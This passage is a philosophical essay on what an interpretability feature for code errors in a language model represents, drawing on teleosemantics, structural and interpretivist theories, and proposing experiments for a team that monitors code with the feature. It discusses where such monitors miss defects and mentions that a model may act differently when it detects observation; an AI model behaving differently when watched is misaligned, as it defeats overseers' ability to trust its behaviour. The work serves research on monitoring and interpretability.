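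Yetman's own conditions for a state to count as a representation at all are that it carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A code-error feature might meet all of these for defects and also for mentions, and Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent. Errors are still useful evidence of *which* thing a feature represents, even if a representation doesn't have to be capable of them. We can call the map with the wrong side streets a bad map of Toronto only because we have already decided that it is a map of Toronto.

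## Whether the question has a single right answer

Some philosophers think that internal states get their content from their relations to one another, much as a map counts as a map of Toronto partly because its lines are arranged like the city's streets. A single line could stand for a street anywhere, and on this view it is a mistake to ask what one code-error feature represents on its own. Others think that only the behaviour of the whole system can settle what the feature represents, or that nothing settles it completely. A company's monitoring team would test an alarm based on the feature differently under each view.

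### Programs or talk about programs

On a structural account, a group of internal states represents a domain if the relations among the states preserve relations among the things in the domain, as with the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what this would require of a model that has only processed text. Williams discusses a study that compared models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, but the match was modest.

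Matches like this are easy to find, and many mean nothing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Its later processing must respond to the relations, and its success must depend on how well they match the domain. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence of the first condition. They extracted the change in activations that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. In some cases the model then named the right capital, such as Beijing for China. In others the right capital only became more likely, and in 37 per cent of cases nothing changed.

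A model might also exploit a correspondence with the wrong thing. Its colour activations may mirror how people use colour words, which itself mirrors the colours. Likewise, the features around a code-error feature may mirror how faults are related or how people and interpreters talk about them. The two structures differ, as these four faults show:

| Fault | Repair | What Python reports |
|---|---|---|
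| A loop runs one step past the end of a list | Change the loop's limit | `IndexError` |
| A loop stops one step too soon | Change the loop's limit | Nothing |
| A variable's name is misspelled | Correct the name | `NameError` |
| A program uses the `math` library without importing it | Add an import line | `NameError` |

The two loops are similar as faults in programs, but the last two faults are more alike in how people talk about programs, because both lead to a message that some name is not defined.

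Representational similarity analysis, which Baker and colleagues describe as a way of comparing brains and networks, could measure whether a model's activations depend more on the faults in programs or on what people say about them. The experimenter records the activations for each faulty program, subtracts those for a sound version, and calculates the distance between every pair of results. Suppose the average distance is 1.0 for faults that share neither a repair nor a message, 0.4 for those that share only a repair, and 0.9 for those that share only a message. Sharing a repair then reduces the distance by 0.6 and sharing a message by only 0.1, so the activations track repairs more closely than messages. The faults should appear in varied code, with some off-by-one errors in loops and others in list slices, since two faults might otherwise be close only because the code looks alike.

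Williams suggests testing whether the model exploits either structure by strengthening each correspondence separately and seeing which change improves performance more. Here, the experimenter could move the activations for the loop that stops too soon towards those for the loop that runs too far, or towards those for other faults that Python doesn't report.

On Williams's view, what counts as better performance depends on how developers trained the model. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. Williams counts that answer as a success for a model that has only been pretrained, and as a failure for one whose later training rewarded true answers. The same experiment could therefore be evidence that a feature represents code defects in one model and the likelihood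 that someone will mention them in another.

The structure of a network's activations may also not be enough to determine what they represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* warns that structural conditions may not fully explain how a state can be true or false. For example, reversing the sign of every activation would leave the distances between them unchanged, so those distances can't show which end of a direction stands for broken code and which for sound code. To find that out, the experimenter still has to look at what causes the activations and what they affect.

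A monitoring team that accepted the structural view would stop relying on one feature. It would collect many known faults, including some that raise no error, and flag any code change whose activations are close to those of the known faults. The payment calculation that charges for one day too many has an off-by-one error, as do the two loops. If the activations mirror programs, those for the calculation should be close to those for the loops, even though Python reports no error and the reviewer approves the code.

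### Interpreting the whole model

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers traces this project, known as radical interpretation, to Donald Davidson, who proposed a version in 1973 that used only facts about behaviour. Interpretivists hold that having a belief is, roughly, being a system that makes the most sense when interpreted as having that belief.

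On this view, a single feature seems too small a unit. Chalmers points out that if a model's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. A code-error feature has the same ambiguities. It might be active when a model judges that a line is faulty, plans to write a faulty line for a debugging exercise, or considers what would happen if the line were faulty.

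Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. For the payment calculation and the reviewer who approves everything, an invented log might read:

- Judges (probability 0.90): this calculation charges for one day too many.
- Judges (probability 0.02): the reviewer will mention it.

Both answers can be correct at once. If we attribute content to the whole model, we no longer have to choose between the defect and the likelihood of a mention, and no single feature has to represent either.

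Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can identify attitudes like these only by watching a model in many different situations. They use the philosophical distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. Belief should depend on the evidence, whereas acceptance can also depend on the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two.

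An experimenter could try to separate accepting that a function works from being sure that it does. They would give a coding agent the same evidence about the function each time, but say in some runs that it will run once in a throwaway script and in others that it will control a medical device. If the agent builds on the function in the first case and rewrites it in the second, it had probably accepted that the function works without being sure of it.

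Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience: weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field. Researchers used to study this sense with signals that covered the whole fish. They then observed the fish catching prey and found that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Someone who studies a code-error feature only in terminal sessions could similarly miss a use that appears only when an agent is choosing between two libraries.

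Behaviour doesn't fully settle the question either. A model that doesn't fix a bug may have missed it, may have noticed it but expected nobody to care, or may be following an instruction to change as little as possible. Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate for similar reasons. Friedman and Duede add that a model may act differently if it detects that someone is observing it. Evidence from inside the network can help with both problems. Friedman and Duede want behavioural research to guide the study of that evidence, much as knowing that birds fly helps a biologist understand a feather. Lewis's version of the project also allows internal evidence, and Chalmers adapts that version to networks by giving the interpreter the weights, the activations and relevant facts about the environment.

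On this view, the monitoring team should compare the alarm with what the model does in another task. For a sample of code changes, the team could remove the reviewer's record, give the model the contract, and ask it to write tests for the payment code. If the model often writes a test that exposes a fault while the feature stays inactive, it can detect defects that the alarm misses. The team could then use the model's tests as a second monitor, though this would require an extra run for each change.

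### Accepting a range of contents

The debate over what a frog's visual state represents suggests that the question may have no single right answer. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, uses Neander's ordering of the candidate contents, in which the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. A network might similarly track unmatched names in order to track defects, and defects in order to predict remarks, which would put the text-cue, defect and mention readings on a single scale. Bergman argues that the frog's state has no unique content on its scale, and that this is a fact about the frog, not a flaw in theories based on function.

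What the feature represents may be indeterminate in the way that the word "bald" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but the word is still useful, and it is wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair. The frog's state is also indeterminate within limits, since it might represent a fly or food but not a distant helicopter. A code-error feature might likewise be indeterminate between a defect and a coming remark about one, and still clearly not represent the Golden Gate Bridge. On this view, the misspelled `add` in a terminal session is a clear case, because every reading counts the feature's activity as correct, while an unnoticed defect is a borderline case.

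Bergman mainly argues that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give for the frog, and that the best explanation is that there is more than one right answer. The frog's state may have several contents, each useful for explaining something different. This argument is not very strong by itself, because people also disagree about many questions that have a single answer.

Bergman also gives a reason to expect less indeterminacy in more complex systems. A frog that has swallowed some air-gun pellets might learn to ignore any dark speck that follows a pop. If the frog's state represented small dark things, learning would have made the frog worse at reporting them. It seems more natural to say that the frog has become better at detecting flies or food. In general, the more ways a system has of detecting something, and the more uses it has for the result, the fewer contents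 fit them all.

An experimenter can investigate how wide the range of readings is. If a feature responds to the same fault through every route in the `lookup` experiment and contributes to all four tasks in the `largest` experiment, including repairs when the reviewer never comments, the range narrows to something close to "defect". If it responds only to a few odd patterns and affects only predicted comments, all three readings remain.

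Frances Egan goes further than Bergman. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she treats content as a "gloss" that theorists add to a causal explanation for their own purposes. On her view, a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. Someone explaining how the frog's prey-catching mechanism works may interpret its state as "small dark moving thing", while someone explaining how the frog survives may prefer "food". By the same reasoning, an engineer could say that a feature represents a code defect, a researcher who studies text prediction could say that it represents the likelihood that someone will mention one, and neither would be mistaken.

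Egan also doubts that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's can ever make content precise enough. In the comments on Gualtiero's post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan notes that any relation they propose between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows. The philosopher Dan Ryder replies that natural causal explanations are given in terms of whole objects. For example, protons attract electrons, and nobody would attribute the attraction to undetached parts of protons. Ken Aizawa responds that this doesn't settle the frog's case, because "moving black dot" also belongs to a natural explanation. Ryder's reply rules out bizarre contents, but the code case is like the frog's, because odd names, defects and remarks can all appear in a natural explanation of what a feature does.

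Heemskerk (2025) argues, against Egan, that content has a real explanatory role in some cognitive neuroscience, even by Egan's own demanding criteria. Other critics think more is indeterminate than Egan allows. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, suggests that the indeterminacy may affect which computation a system performs, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that it affects which physical states are the vehicles of content. The problem of vehicles arises when a sparse autoencoder splits one concept into several features, because researchers then have to decide which of them they are asking about.

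A monitoring team that accepted a range of answers about what the feature represents would replace the label "code error" with a record of the conditions it had tested and how often the feature was active in each. The team could still choose to interpret the feature as representing a defect. It would then count the feature's inactivity on the payment calculation as a miss, but this choice would not make the feature respond to the calculation.

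### Categories without a human name

All the candidates so far are things people already have words for. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers a system that sorts things into a category that no human word or phrase matches. Our words and phrases fit the Claude 3 Sonnet feature awkwardly at best. It is active on misspelled variables, a harmless negative count, functions named after crashes and scripts that deliberately exit with an error code. "Defect" doesn't cover all of these, and "a complaint is coming" may not either.

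Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call internal states with no adequate human equivalent "xeno-representations". They argue for them partly by counting. You can number all finite descriptions, but an idealised space of internal states has too many possible properties to number, so some properties have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and have only finitely many states, so every property has a finite description, even if it is just an enormous list of states. For real networks, the argument shows at most that the great majority of properties have no description short enough to read. It doesn't show that networks use any of these properties, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

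They also distinguish identifying a state from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a feature, measure when it is active and find out what it causes without being able to say what it represents.

An experiment could test whether a feature's category is one humans have no name for or one they can't learn. People would study a few hundred snippets labeled with the feature's activity, then predict its activity on new ones. If they predict well but can't define the category, they have learned it from examples, which *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* suggests may sometimes be possible. If they fail but a second network trained on the same snippets succeeds, the category may have no human equivalent, or the autoencoder may have combined two ordinary features into one.

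Pierucci and colleagues warn that monitoring usually covers only the categories that people can specify. A team worried about this could search all features, labelled or not, for those more active on code that later failed a test. It would then have to check the strongest candidates on new code to rule out chance matches.

### Predicting the unnoticed defect

People who disagree about all of this can still predict how the alarm will respond to defects that nobody will mention. Before the test, each person writes down how often they expect it to go off for 200 programs with such defects, and for sound versions of the same programs, when the reviewer approves everything. If it goes off for 150 of the defective programs and 10 of the sound ones, it has caught 75 per cent of the defects, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and is useful to the company. If it goes off for only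 12 of the defective programs and 10 of the sound ones, it is useless in this situation. The company can reach either conclusion without deciding whether the feature misrepresented the defects it missed.

A claim about content still matters because it leads to predictions about untested cases. Someone who thinks the feature represents defects will expect the alarm to keep working when the company adopts a new programming language, while someone who thinks its content is indeterminate between defects and odd-looking names has less reason to expect that. The company can find out by repeating the test in the new language. Until then, the 75 per cent applies only to programs like the 200 it tested.
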